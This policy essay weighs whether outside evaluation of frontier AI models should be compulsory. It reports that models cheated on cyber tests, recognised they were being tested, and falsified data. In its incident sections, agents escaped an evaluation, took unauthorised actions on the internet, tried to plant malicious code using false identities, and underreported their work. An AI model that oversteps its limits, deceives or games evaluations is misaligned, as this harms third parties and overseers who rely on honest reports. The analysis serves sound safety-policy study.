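A test is valid if its result reflects the danger it is meant to measure. Zero Energy, the simulated company network that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into in all 12 attempts, could mislead in both directions. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) built it without planting a way in, so the models had to find their own. But Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several ways the task was easier than attacking a real company. The network had automated protection, but nobody was watching for intruders. AISI had turned off some Windows security features that did not work well in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the machines outside them.

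The result may also understate what the models can do. AISI thinks better software tools, a larger budget or a human guiding the model could all improve the result. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called it a significant step up but warned that it did not prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. The result is good evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can carry out a long attack by itself, but much weaker evidence of how many real companies it could break into.

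Tests also go out of date quickly. Engadget reports that AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in May two other models had already begun to exceed the limits of AISI's earlier cyber tests. Once every new model passes a test, the test can no longer show which of them is more dangerous. A law that named particular tests could soon require obsolete ones.

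A model may do well on a test because it saw the answers in training, which is called contamination. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected contamination and built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. GPT-6 Astra still did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so contamination does not explain all of the improvement.

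Cheating causes a similar problem. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that reaches the answer by a forbidden method may lack the skill the test was meant to measure. But its tendency to cheat may itself be dangerous, and an examiner who looks only at the score will miss it.

### How can a dangerous model pass?

Examiners can underestimate a model if they don't get it to do its best, a problem called weak elicitation. One common cause is a limit on how many tokens (pieces of text) the model can read and write during a task. AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens for each simulated cyberattack, and the model's performance was still improving at that limit.

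Many tests allow far fewer tokens than some tasks need. AISI's February 2026 estimate of how quickly cyber ability was growing assumed a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. Under the 2.5 million limit, AISI would probably have recorded a failure, even though many criminals could afford $168.

Outside evaluators also have little time. Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra before its release. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators generally get days rather than weeks, and often cannot verify the information they are given about the model. With more time, evaluators could design tests for the particular model, repeat them and fix faulty ones. For evaluators who can use only the public version, limits on queries may also leave too few results for reliable statistics.

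Deeper access can help examiners detect deception, but the benefit is limited. Goyal and colleagues used small classifiers in two experiments and four large language models in a third. In the third, they trained detectors to tell the models' lies from honest replies, with between 100 and 3,000 queries per model. Access to one layer of a model's internal activations was crucial, while extra queries and computing power helped modestly. For kinds of lie the detectors had not been trained on, more computing power helped, but more access did not always help.

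Goyal and colleagues also cite an exercise in which a team given a model's weights and training data found an objective its makers had hidden, while a team limited to ordinary queries did not. An examiner may therefore need deep access to find a hidden objective and more computing power to detect unfamiliar lies. A legal right to full access would not be enough if the examiner could not afford the computing power to use it.

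Models can also recognise that they are being tested, and may behave better as a result. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes Apollo's finding that the model expressed this awareness in 41.1% of samples at one high setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5, and in 50.6% at its highest setting. Apollo also found that GPT-6 Astra falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 runs of one simulated task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it concluded that it could learn little about the model from low rates of misbehaviour, because of the model's awareness of testing and the short testing period.

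OpenAI has some evidence that the improvement is real. It had GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol continue 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to earlier models. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. The gap remained when OpenAI left out every task in which either model had shown signs of recognising a test. However, this check would miss cases in which a model recognised the test without showing it.

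A model's knowledge that it is being tested weakens evidence of good behaviour more than evidence of dangerous ability. A model that breaks into a simulated network has shown that it can do so, even if it knew the network was fake. But its good behaviour during a test might not continue outside it.

### Do outside examiners find what developers missed?

Compulsory outside evaluation is worth little if developers already find the same problems. Its value depends on added detection, which is the share of dangerous models that the evaluation finds but the developer's own testing would have missed. Individual cases show that this share is above zero, but nobody can calculate it yet because nobody knows how many dangerous models both the evaluator and the developer have missed.

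SecureBio found that a version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its classifiers off had almost stopped refusing one kind of hazardous request. OpenAI might eventually have noticed this itself, but it had not fixed the problem when it handed over the model 22 days before release.

The two flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent in 2025 were clearly new discoveries. According to OpenAI, CAISI's team combined expertise in conventional cybersecurity and AI agents. A developer's own staff could have the same mix of skills, but in this case OpenAI's protections had not stopped the attack.

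AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra is even more informative, because OpenAI's own test had given the opposite impression. Both organisations tested whether a model struggling with a hacking exercise would attack systems it had no permission to touch. OpenAI planted forbidden targets near some of the hardest exercises. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on them in 55.4% of runs at its highest setting, while GPT-6 Astra mounted none.

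In an AISI simulation where the model appeared to have internet access, GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people use, in 29.2% of runs. The figure was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-6 Astra also invented identities to deceive developers. The test involved no real systems, and OpenAI's cyber classifiers were off.

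So the new model looked much safer than the old one in OpenAI's test and more dangerous in AISI's. OpenAI had cautioned that a perfect result with two planted targets was little evidence about other situations, and AISI's result supports that caution. A developer that relied only on its own test could have sincerely believed it had solved the problem.

The size of the problem is less certain. OpenAI gives a lower figure from AISI's work, 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. The two figures may come from different versions of the test or use different definitions of an attack. When AISI ran a version with instructions that more explicitly put the internet off limits, attacks fell to 2 of 500 runs. Clearer instructions therefore prevented most of the attacks, but a company cannot count on every customer to give them.

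The model often considered that it might be in a simulation, and was sometimes right. The result would be much less worrying if the model attacked only when it was right about this. But AISI notes that in earlier incidents, other developers' models wrongly described real surroundings as simulated before they exceeded their limits.

AISI could design this test because models had recently attempted similar attacks on real software. The institute describes finding new kinds of failure as an urgent open problem. An outside examiner may therefore be much better at checking whether a new model repeats a known failure than at finding a new kind.

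In other cases, the developer found the danger first. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in its safety framework. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) attributes this conclusion to internal evaluations over the previous few days and to expert assessments.

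Irregular, a private firm that tests AI models for cyber risk, also examined GPT-6 Astra. It reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in widely used software, but failed most of the firm's medium and hard challenges and all of the hardest ones. The assessment gave outsiders a second opinion on the model's abilities and limits, but it did not alert OpenAI to a danger the company had missed.

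### Does the finding change the release?

SecureBio's finding led OpenAI to supply an updated variant that refused the requests. CAISI's finding came too late to affect the original release of ChatGPT Agent, but it could still help later users, since OpenAI presents the work as an example of testing that improved security.

There is little sign that AISI's finding changed the release of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI knew about the simulated attacks before release and published a summary of them on September 3, the day the rollout began. It relied on classifiers and added monitoring for misbehaviour whenever customers let the model use tools. But OpenAI says its internal use of the model shaped these safeguards, and does not credit AISI with them. The safeguards may have been enough, since AISI notes that OpenAI designed them to block this behaviour. AISI tested the model without them, so its result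 does not show whether the released product was safe.

The company's own cyber tests had a larger effect. OpenAI made the public version refuse advanced requests, such as those for working attacks on software flaws, and planned to give vetted security specialists fewer restrictions. According to Fortune (2026), the model refused 91.5% of inappropriate requests in one evaluation and complied with the rest, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Refusals can also harm defenders, who may ask for help with a flaw to repair it.

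OpenAI also cancelled a release because of its own tests. It had planned to put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October 2026. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said in late September that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users accurately what work it had done.

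This is the strongest evidence that an evaluation can stop a release, because OpenAI gave up a product it had planned to sell. But it does not show that outside examiners are needed. AISI had found a similar weakness in the underlying model, GPT-6 Astra, which may have made OpenAI more alert to it, but OpenAI attributed the decision to its internal tests. No published evidence shows that an outsider changed its mind.

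The release of GPT-6.2 Astra in November makes the decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra harder to interpret. According to the system card passages that thezvi quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as intended, but its reports on its own work were less complete. Inaccurate reporting was one of the two reasons for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra may still have been much better than the cancelled version. Unless OpenAI publishes comparable scores for both models, along with its pass mark, outsiders cannot tell whether the model improved or OpenAI changed the pass mark.

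In these cases, developers limited or cancelled releases because of their own tests, while outside evaluators mainly prompted repairs. These evaluators worked by agreement and had no power to stop a release, so the cases do not show that outsiders could never stop one. The developers had chosen to cooperate, so they were probably more willing to act on a bad result than a developer that would refuse evaluation. Compulsory evaluation could have more effect on such a developer, but these cases provide no direct evidence that it would.

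### Does the change prevent harm?

Stronger safeguards make misuse harder but not impossible. AISI found a way past the safeguards of every system it had tested by December 2025. But its experts needed more time to find universal jailbreaks, which defeat a model's safety rules across many kinds of request. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that the time rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. A delay of several hours may discourage a casual user, but probably not a determined group. The increase also doesn't show how much evaluation contributed, since developers have their own reasons to improve safeguards.

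Holding back a model may only postpone the danger. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and its developer cannot then withdraw it or make users keep its safeguards. AISI found that two such models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had cyber abilities similar to those of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI cautions that these figures do not predict how soon open models will match the most recent advances.

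Several months can still be valuable if people use them to repair vulnerable systems. An evaluation can also help them do so without affecting the release. After the Zero Energy result, the National Cyber Security Centre urged British organisations to reassess their risks and take outdated systems offline. OpenAI found two previously unknown software flaws while testing GPT-6 Astra and began reporting them to the software's maintainers. These benefits depend on someone sharing the findings.

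The model an examiner approves may also differ from the one people later use. Developers can change a model's weights, instructions or safeguards without changing its name. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively agreeable, and the company reversed it within four days. Researchers who had tested the model just before the update could not know whether their findings still applied.

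Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, looked for such changes in six OpenAI models. They collected 69,600 observations over two months, using a label that OpenAI attaches to a model's answers to identify the configuration that produced them. None of the six was stable enough for later users to be sure they were getting the system someone else had tested. A changed label may reflect only a change in the supporting software, so it does not prove that the model has become more dangerous. But an examiner who sees the model only once, before release, cannot tell which kind of change has happened since.

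Even when a change prevents harm, it is hard to prove that it did. Nobody will learn what GPT-6.1 Astra would have done in public, just as nobody learned what detained psychiatric patients would have done if free. The absence of a catastrophe is also weak evidence for evaluation, because catastrophes would be rare even without it (the problem of low base rates).

If records of near misses showed that similar models nearly caused harm less often after thorough evaluations than after brief ones, that would be some evidence of protection. But the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a study led by researchers in China and Britain, assessed 24 countries using public information and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

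The evidence for the fourth link is therefore mostly that flaws were repaired and abilities were delayed. These changes plausibly reduce risk, but they do not show how many people an evaluation has protected.

### Harm caused by testing

Some evaluations have endangered people outside the companies involved. In the Hugging Face breach of July 2026, the agents that escaped from OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluation also broke into parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI later traced the incident to particularly difficult problems in ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises.

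METR's investigation in August found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation scored them, not to steal the answers. The exercise was meant to measure dangerous behaviour in a closed environment, but it produced that behaviour in the real world.

Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during the company's own cybersecurity evaluations. According to Help Net Security, a configuration error had left an outside firm's testing environment connected to the internet. Anthropic said the evaluations went back to April, so some of the intrusions may have happened months before the public learned of them.

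Government examiners can make similar mistakes. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cyber exercise with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the real internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press a volunteer to accept it. The volunteer refused. AISI found no evidence of lasting damage, but said that several attempts had nearly succeeded.

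AISI had allowed internet access so that the models could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the models' full ability. It had not told the agents to keep away from real people. It had also worded some tasks incorrectly, so they appeared to the agents impossible to complete within the intended limits. Other agents crossed those limits even with correct instructions. The behaviour began on July 25, but AISI's general security monitoring did not raise an alarm until July 28. Staff then stopped the evaluation within about an hour.

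The testing firm Irregular also reported that OpenAI models had gone beyond the limits of a test. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI acknowledged Irregular's and AISI's cases on the day of AISI's disclosure. The reported actions included GPT-5.6 Sol reusing access credentials that another agent had left behind. In one case, the model was also involved with a server set up to exploit a software flaw, but OpenAI found no evidence that any real system had contacted it. OpenAI points out that in AISI's case nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could use the internet.

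AISI and OpenAI have since tightened their controls, and better isolation should prevent some of these accidents. But to find out what a model can do, examiners remove its safeguards, give it a difficult task and make the surroundings realistic, and these same conditions make the test dangerous. If a law required such tests for every frontier model, more examiners would be handling models in this state, and their ability to contain a model would matter as much as their ability to assess it.

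These incidents did more visible damage than the evaluations visibly prevented. That does not show that testing causes more harm than it prevents, because prevented harm, unlike a breach, leaves no victims or records.

### Can an evaluation at release come too late?

Evaluation before release makes most sense if the danger comes from customers. A criminal who wants help from a new model usually has to wait until the developer releases it. But a model that goes beyond its instructions can do harm before release, as soon as the developer gives it tools and access to the outside world.

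The Hugging Face breach was of this second kind. The main model involved was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, according to Standart's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*. A law that required evaluation only before release would not have applied to that model.

The incident, in which a model broke into another company's systems during a test, also fell outside California's reporting rules. Goyal and colleagues note that SB 53 requires developers to report only "critical safety incidents", which it defines narrowly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation.

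OpenAI has responded by treating development itself as dangerous. Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reports that the company paused some of its work for two weeks after the breach. It now requires tests of a model's behaviour before staff can use it, then restricts its use for a period, and it monitors training and evaluations as well as finished products. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI later paused training of its most capable models and resumed only after cutting off their internet access.

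A model can also be dangerous when the company uses it internally, even if it never escapes. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, which roughly means it could significantly speed up AI development. OpenAI's staff were using it before the release. An examiner who arrives three weeks before release can still recommend limits on customers' use, but by then the company may have used the model to help build its successor.

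The draft SAFE AI Act would address some of this by moving the examination to before internal use. But the Hugging Face breach happened during an evaluation, so the danger could also begin during an earlier evaluation. To prevent such a breach, a rule would have to cover how developers and examiners contain a model during training and testing, before there are results to report.

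## What would have to be true for compulsion to be justified?

Outside evaluators have found real faults in AI models, but most worked by invitation, and some evaluations have caused harm. A law that forces an evaluation on an unwilling developer therefore needs a separate justification. Lawmakers could appeal to the developer's own good, the protection of other people, the consent a company gives by entering a regulated trade, or the public's right to know the risks it bears. A reason too weak to justify a forced evaluation may still justify a milder duty.

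### The developer's own good

Paternalism means overriding someone's choice for their own benefit. An evaluation can benefit a developer, as OpenAI benefited when CAISI found flaws in ChatGPT Agent. But John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person's own good "is not a sufficient warrant" for using force against them.

Mill made an exception for ignorance. If someone is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back, since the person crossing does not want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, Mill thought others should warn him and let him decide. The state can nearly always warn a frontier developer in time, and the developer's staff usually understand the model better than officials do. If only the developer's interests were at stake, the state could offer an evaluation and let the developer decline.

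The paternalistic argument for compulsion is stronger when developers compete. Every developer might prefer to test thoroughly if its rivals did too, but fear falling behind if it tested alone. In *Principles of Political Economy*, Mill discussed factory workers who would all gain from a shorter working day. If they agreed to work fewer hours, each could earn more by breaking the agreement, so they might need a law to get what they all wanted.

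A developer that takes extra care alone can fall behind its rivals. Anthropic, for example, postponed pretraining, the first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks to improve its next model's security and behaviour. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called this "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A rule that slowed every developer equally would spare the careful ones this disadvantage. This explains why a company might ask the state to compel it, but it does not justify compelling a company that would rather nobody had to be evaluated.

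### Protecting other people

Mill's harm principle allows society to use force against someone only to prevent harm to others. Mill called trade "a social act" because anyone who sells to the public affects other people's interests. A company that sells AI models therefore has a weaker claim to be left alone than a person whose choices affect only themselves.

Mandatory testing before release is difficult to justify because the model has not yet hurt anyone. Mill accepted that governments may act to prevent crimes and accidents, but thought this power much easier to abuse than the power to punish, since almost any freedom could make some crime easier. He opposed a ban on poison, for example, because people buy it for innocent purposes as well as for murder. He also opposed requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase, because that would make poison expensive and sometimes impossible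 to obtain. He preferred to have sellers label it and record the buyer, the quantity and the purpose.

Most uses of AI are innocent too, so Mill's reasoning favours rules that leave ordinary users alone. An evaluation that takes three weeks and leaves the developer free to release the model resembles Mill's register. It is more like the doctor's certificate if customers have to wait for an official to approve each model.

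Mill's preference for mild rules may suit poison better than AI. A register of sales helps the police catch a poisoner after one murder and deters other poisoners. A model that helped someone start an epidemic could contribute to thousands of deaths before anyone traced it. If a model acted outside its instructions, there might be no criminal to catch.

A developer can often prevent misuse that the police cannot, even though it could object that the criminal is responsible. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay of November 30, Amodei (2026) accepts that whether someone can misuse a system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developer's safeguards and "how they test them".

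Protecting others can justify a compulsory examination even if it doesn't benefit the party being examined. Mill thought society could rightly compel people to testify in court, although a witness usually gains nothing by it. A developer with information about a serious danger to the public is in a similar position.

If this is the reason for compelling an evaluation, the state should not present the evaluation as a service to the developer. The benefits of a service don't justify compulsion, because the developer could get them by agreeing to the test. Calling the examiner a helper would also recreate the confusion that troubled Alan Stone in the army sergeant's case. An engineer who sees the examiner as a consultant may reveal something that the regulator later uses to fine the company.

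The stated reason for an examination also affects how far it may go and who should control it. If the purpose is to help the client, extending the examination can always seem worthwhile, but if the purpose is to protect others, it should stop once the examiners have answered the questions about danger. Clients normally choose who provides a service to them, but if the public is the beneficiary, a public body should choose the examiner.

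### Consent by entering a regulated trade

In *United States v. Biswell* (1972), the Supreme Court reasoned that someone who chooses to become a licensed gun dealer knows that officials will inspect their records and stock. One could similarly argue that a company consents to evaluation by building frontier models.

In his essay *Of the Original Contract* (1748), David Hume mocked the idea that staying counts as consent. He compared it to claiming that a man carried onto a ship while asleep has accepted the captain's authority because he is free to jump into the sea. AI developers chose to enter the business, but OpenAI started in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, before any law required evaluations. If staying in business counts as consent, a legislature can obtain consent to almost any rule by passing it. The argument therefore works only if there is already another good reason for the law.

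Advance notice still makes a law fairer. A developer that starts training a model after a rule takes effect can plan for the evaluation. Under a rule like the EU's, which applies to models on the European market, it can also choose to sell elsewhere. If a law requires evaluation before internal use, a developer subject to it can avoid evaluation only by not building the model or by moving abroad. The developer's consent is therefore least meaningful under such a law, even though evaluating a model that early may protect the public most.

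### The public's right to know

People who never use AI still bear some of its risks, without being asked whether they accept them. Information about how models behave may not help each person avoid a dangerous one, but people can use it when they vote or campaign. In a September poll, 64% of Americans said AI was developing "too fast", according to AP. Those Americans cannot easily tell whether they are right if only the developers have that information.

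After gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, the US Congress required American plants to publish how much of certain toxic chemicals they released. The plants did not need anyone's approval to keep operating. Reported releases fell over the following years, but the plants supplied the figures themselves. Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton (2006) compared some of them with readings from government air monitors, which did not always show the reported reductions.

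The right to know therefore supports a duty to publish, and some independent checking when published figures may be wrong, but not an examination whose results the government keeps secret.

Publication needs limits, because details of a biological test could help an attacker. Under Amodei's plan, as summarized in HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), developers would disclose serious incidents publicly but could give the most sensitive material only to evaluators or regulators. A public report could still state that an examiner found a serious weakness and whether the developer fixed it.

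### Does compulsory evaluation serve its aim?

Of these reasons, only the protection of others can justify imposing an evaluation on a developer that refuses one, and even that does not justify every measure a government might adopt in its name. Courts in many countries use a proportionality test to decide how far a government may go. The measure must have a legitimate aim, help achieve that aim, be no more restrictive than necessary, and bring benefits that outweigh the burdens it imposes.

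Preventing mass deaths is a legitimate aim. Gathering intelligence about foreign competitors may also be legitimate, but it does not justify punishing a company for refusing a safety test. Protecting established companies from new rivals is not a legitimate aim.

HotAir accuses Anthropic of the last of these. Much of the article is personal insinuation without evidence, but it also relays a complaint that can be checked. Anthropic's draft bill reportedly defines frontier models as those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, about a hundredth of what today's leading models require. Heavy duties on everyone above that line would burden many companies far from the frontier. But smaller companies would be exempt if the draft keeps the revenue and spending thresholds in Anthropic's June framework. Lawmakers can test the accusation by checking whether the bill covers anyone whose models could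 not plausibly cause a catastrophe.

To be suitable, a measure only has to help. Evaluations have helped when developers cooperated, by finding faults that the developers then repaired. But Common Dreams reports that Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argue that regulating models one at a time is doomed because nobody knows how to reliably determine how dangerous a model might become. They expect the result to be "safety-washing", in which companies continue as before with official approval.

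This argument is persuasive for unfamiliar dangers, which examiners have so far been bad at anticipating. It is weaker for known ones, such as a model that no longer refuses a hazardous request. It is also a good reason not to treat a pass as proof of safety. An examiner could report what it tested, what it found and what it could not check, without certifying the model.

HotAir also objects that Amodei's law would apply only to American developers. It points to the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, which ranks 0.6 points behind GPT-6 Astra on one index. If anyone can download an equally dangerous foreign model, keeping an American one off the market will prevent less misuse. But an evaluation could still reveal that a developer is about to lose control of a model inside its own company, as happened before the Hugging Face breach, and foreign competition does not make such an accident less harmful.

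Amodei would address the problem by combining testing with tighter controls on exports to China. This would help American companies keep their lead and give them time to develop models more carefully, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). The public would benefit from that time only if the companies used it to take more care.

### Would something milder work?

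Compulsion is unnecessary if a milder measure would protect people as well. Lawmakers have at least six to consider.

Liability makes a company pay for harm after it happens, which gives the company a reason to prevent it. The company decides how, which is an advantage when it knows more than the regulator. But the economist Steven Shavell pointed out in 1984 that liability works poorly if the company could not afford to pay for all the harm or might escape being sued.

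Both problems could arise with frontier AI. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November 2026, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, but a severe epidemic could cost many times that. Victims might also be unable to prove which model the attacker used. Liability is therefore better suited to frequent, moderate harms than to catastrophes.

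Amodei wants both liability and testing. InfoCom reports that under his proposal, companies would remain liable even if they met the new safety requirements. A developer that passed a test would therefore still have a reason to look for dangers the examiner had missed.

**Insurance** would turn the risk of a future lawsuit into a regular cost. Insurers could charge careful developers less, but they need a record of past losses to set premiums, and no such record exists for AI catastrophes. The nuclear industry had a similar problem in the 1950s, and Congress responded with the Price–Anderson Act of 1957, which limited what plant operators would have to pay after an accident. An AI insurer might also refuse to sell a policy without an evaluation. If the law made insurance compulsory, developers would then have to submit to an evaluation by a private company, which might be no milder than one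 by the state.

**Published safety reports** leave the testing to the developer. AEI considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Ziosi describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early may entrench ineffective policies, while waiting may leave society exposed. Disclosure gives officials more evidence before they decide on stricter rules.

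Amodei made much the same proposal in June 2025, calling for a national standard that would require developers to publish how they tested their models and reduced the risks, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. He argued that companies already published this information but might lose the incentive to do so as their models became more powerful. He now also wants mandatory testing and a power to block models.

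But an honest report can still mislead, as the conflicting results from OpenAI's and the AI Security Institute's tests of GPT-6 Astra show.

**Incident reporting** lets companies learn from one another's accidents and near misses. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system where American pilots can report mistakes that nearly caused a crash. AI developers could do something similar at little cost. Ziosi expects serious AI incidents to become more frequent. The reports would also help officials estimate the risk, but they could come too late to prevent the first disaster of a new kind.

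**Legal protection for outside researchers** would allow more scrutiny by people the developer did not choose. A researcher who tries to defeat a model's safeguards may break the company's terms of use and lose their account or be sued. Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024 that developers promise not to punish good-faith research, and a law could require that promise. But most outside researchers would still see only the released model with its safeguards on, so they could not warn anyone before release.

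Voluntary testing can give examiners deep access. Anthropic let METR review internal data and interview staff, WPXI reports. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. People who are compelled to cooperate may be much less forthcoming in interviews.

Amodei believes companies can also push one another to do better. He writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible, but he is describing his own company's influence, and the pressure works only on developers that want the same recruits. According to InfoCom, he also accepts that a single company could endanger the public by going back on its voluntary commitments.

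All six measures could probably provide much of the protection lawmakers want from compulsory evaluation, but none would guarantee an examiner access to an unreleased model if its developer refused. If compulsion is necessary, it is mainly for developers who refuse access.

A law could accept any voluntary evaluation that met a public standard, and order an evaluation only if a developer refused or a warning sign appeared, such as a model escaping its test environment. Little would change for developers that already cooperate. The main drawback is that a developer could release its model while contesting the order, so the law would also have to delay the release briefly.

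### Do the benefits outweigh the costs?

The final step compares the harm that compulsion prevents with the harm it causes. For a single model, compulsion passes this test if:

*p* × *d* × *a* × *H* > *C* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *D* + *E*

The left side is the harm an evaluation is expected to prevent, and the right side is its expected cost. The figures below are invented to illustrate the calculation.

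| Symbol | Meaning | Invented figure |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Chance that the model is dangerous | 0.02 |
| *d* | Added detection, the share of dangerous models that the evaluation finds and the developer would have missed | 0.15 |
| *a* | Chance that someone acts on the finding and prevents the harm | 0.8 |
| *H* | Harm the dangerous model would cause | $5 billion |
| *C* | Cost of testing | $5 million |
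| *f* | Chance that the evaluation wrongly flags a safe model | 0.1 |
| *D* | Cost of the delay after a false alarm | $200 million |
| *E* | Expected harm from the testing itself | $1 million |

Suppose the state evaluates 1,000 such models, of which 20 are dangerous. The evaluations find three that the developers missed, and on average someone acts in time on 2.4 of them. This prevents $12 billion of harm, or $12 million per model evaluated.

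The other 980 models are safe, but the evaluations flag 98 of them. Each false alarm costs $200 million, which averages $19.6 million per model evaluated. Testing adds $5 million per model and the harm from testing adds $1 million, for a total of $25.6 million. The expected costs are more than twice the benefit, so compulsion is not justified.

If the harm were $50 billion instead, the benefit would be $120 million and compulsion would easily pass the cost-benefit test. The benefit would equal the cost if the harm were about $10.7 billion.

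A better test could also change the answer. With the harm at $5 billion, reducing false alarms from 10% to 3% would cut the total cost to just under $12 million, slightly less than the benefit. False alarms account for most of the cost in this example, so it would be worth repeating a test before delaying a release.

American transport officials value preventing one death at roughly $13 million when they assess safety rules. At that rate, $5 billion equals fewer than 400 deaths, and $50 billion fewer than 4,000. The thresholds in the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft bill, about 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, are much lower.

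If the harm were $1 billion, the benefit in the example would be only $2.4 million, which is not enough to justify testing every model. A court could still reasonably block a particular model at that threshold, because by then it would have evidence that *p* was high. Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, questions whether a company should write the first draft of a test it will have to meet.

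### The numbers nobody has

Examiners can measure the cost of testing, and could estimate the false-alarm rate by repeating some tests. Developers can estimate the cost of delay, but they have a reason to exaggerate it. The chance that someone acts on a finding depends partly on the law, since an official who can block a release does not need the developer's agreement. Nobody knows how many additional problems mandatory testing would detect. The expected harm from testing is also unknown, because serious testing accidents are too recent and too few to base an estimate on.

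The chance that a model is dangerous and the harm it would cause are the hardest to estimate. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at CAISI, says he thinks the chance of an AI takeover would be something like 50% if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. Even if he is right, his estimate can't be used for *p*, the chance that one particular model is dangerous, because it covers the whole future development of AI and assumes little caution.

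Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* warns against trusting seemingly precise figures for catastrophic risk, and recommends examining how a disaster could actually happen. Its writers have studied environmental risks and say they have no special expertise in AI. Their warning is sensible, but it applies to very low estimates as much as to very high ones.

Amodei rejects the idea that AI has a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how people build and govern it. If so, *p* varies between developers and may be higher for a careless one. But a company may refuse an evaluation to protect its secrets, so refusal doesn't prove carelessness. Treating it as proof would be similar to Maryland's mistake in arguing that Edward McNeil's silence suggested he was a defective delinquent.

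Because the formula multiplies *p* by *H*, people who disagree only about those two values can reach very different answers. For example, if one person expects a 0.1% chance of $1 billion in harm and another expects a 10% chance of $1 trillion, the second person's estimate of the benefit will be 100,000 times as high.

### What the sum leaves out

The formula compares compulsion with doing nothing, so it overestimates the harm compulsion would prevent if developers would test voluntarily or if liability already made them careful. But a developer that expects an outside examiner may test more carefully itself, which would prevent harm even if the examiner found nothing. A developer that relies on passing the evaluation might instead become less careful.

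The sum leaves out rights. It treats a $200 million loss to a company as equal to about 15 deaths, but most people would object more strongly to the deaths. It also treats a fair procedure and an arbitrary one as equal if they cost the same. A company's right to be left alone is weaker than a person's right not to be confined, but its owners, staff and customers still have interests that the state should not damage without good reason.

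The total also does not show who bears the losses. Delay mostly burdens the developer and its customers, while strangers may bear most of the harm. This favours compulsion somewhat, because the developer profits from taking the risk and the strangers do not.

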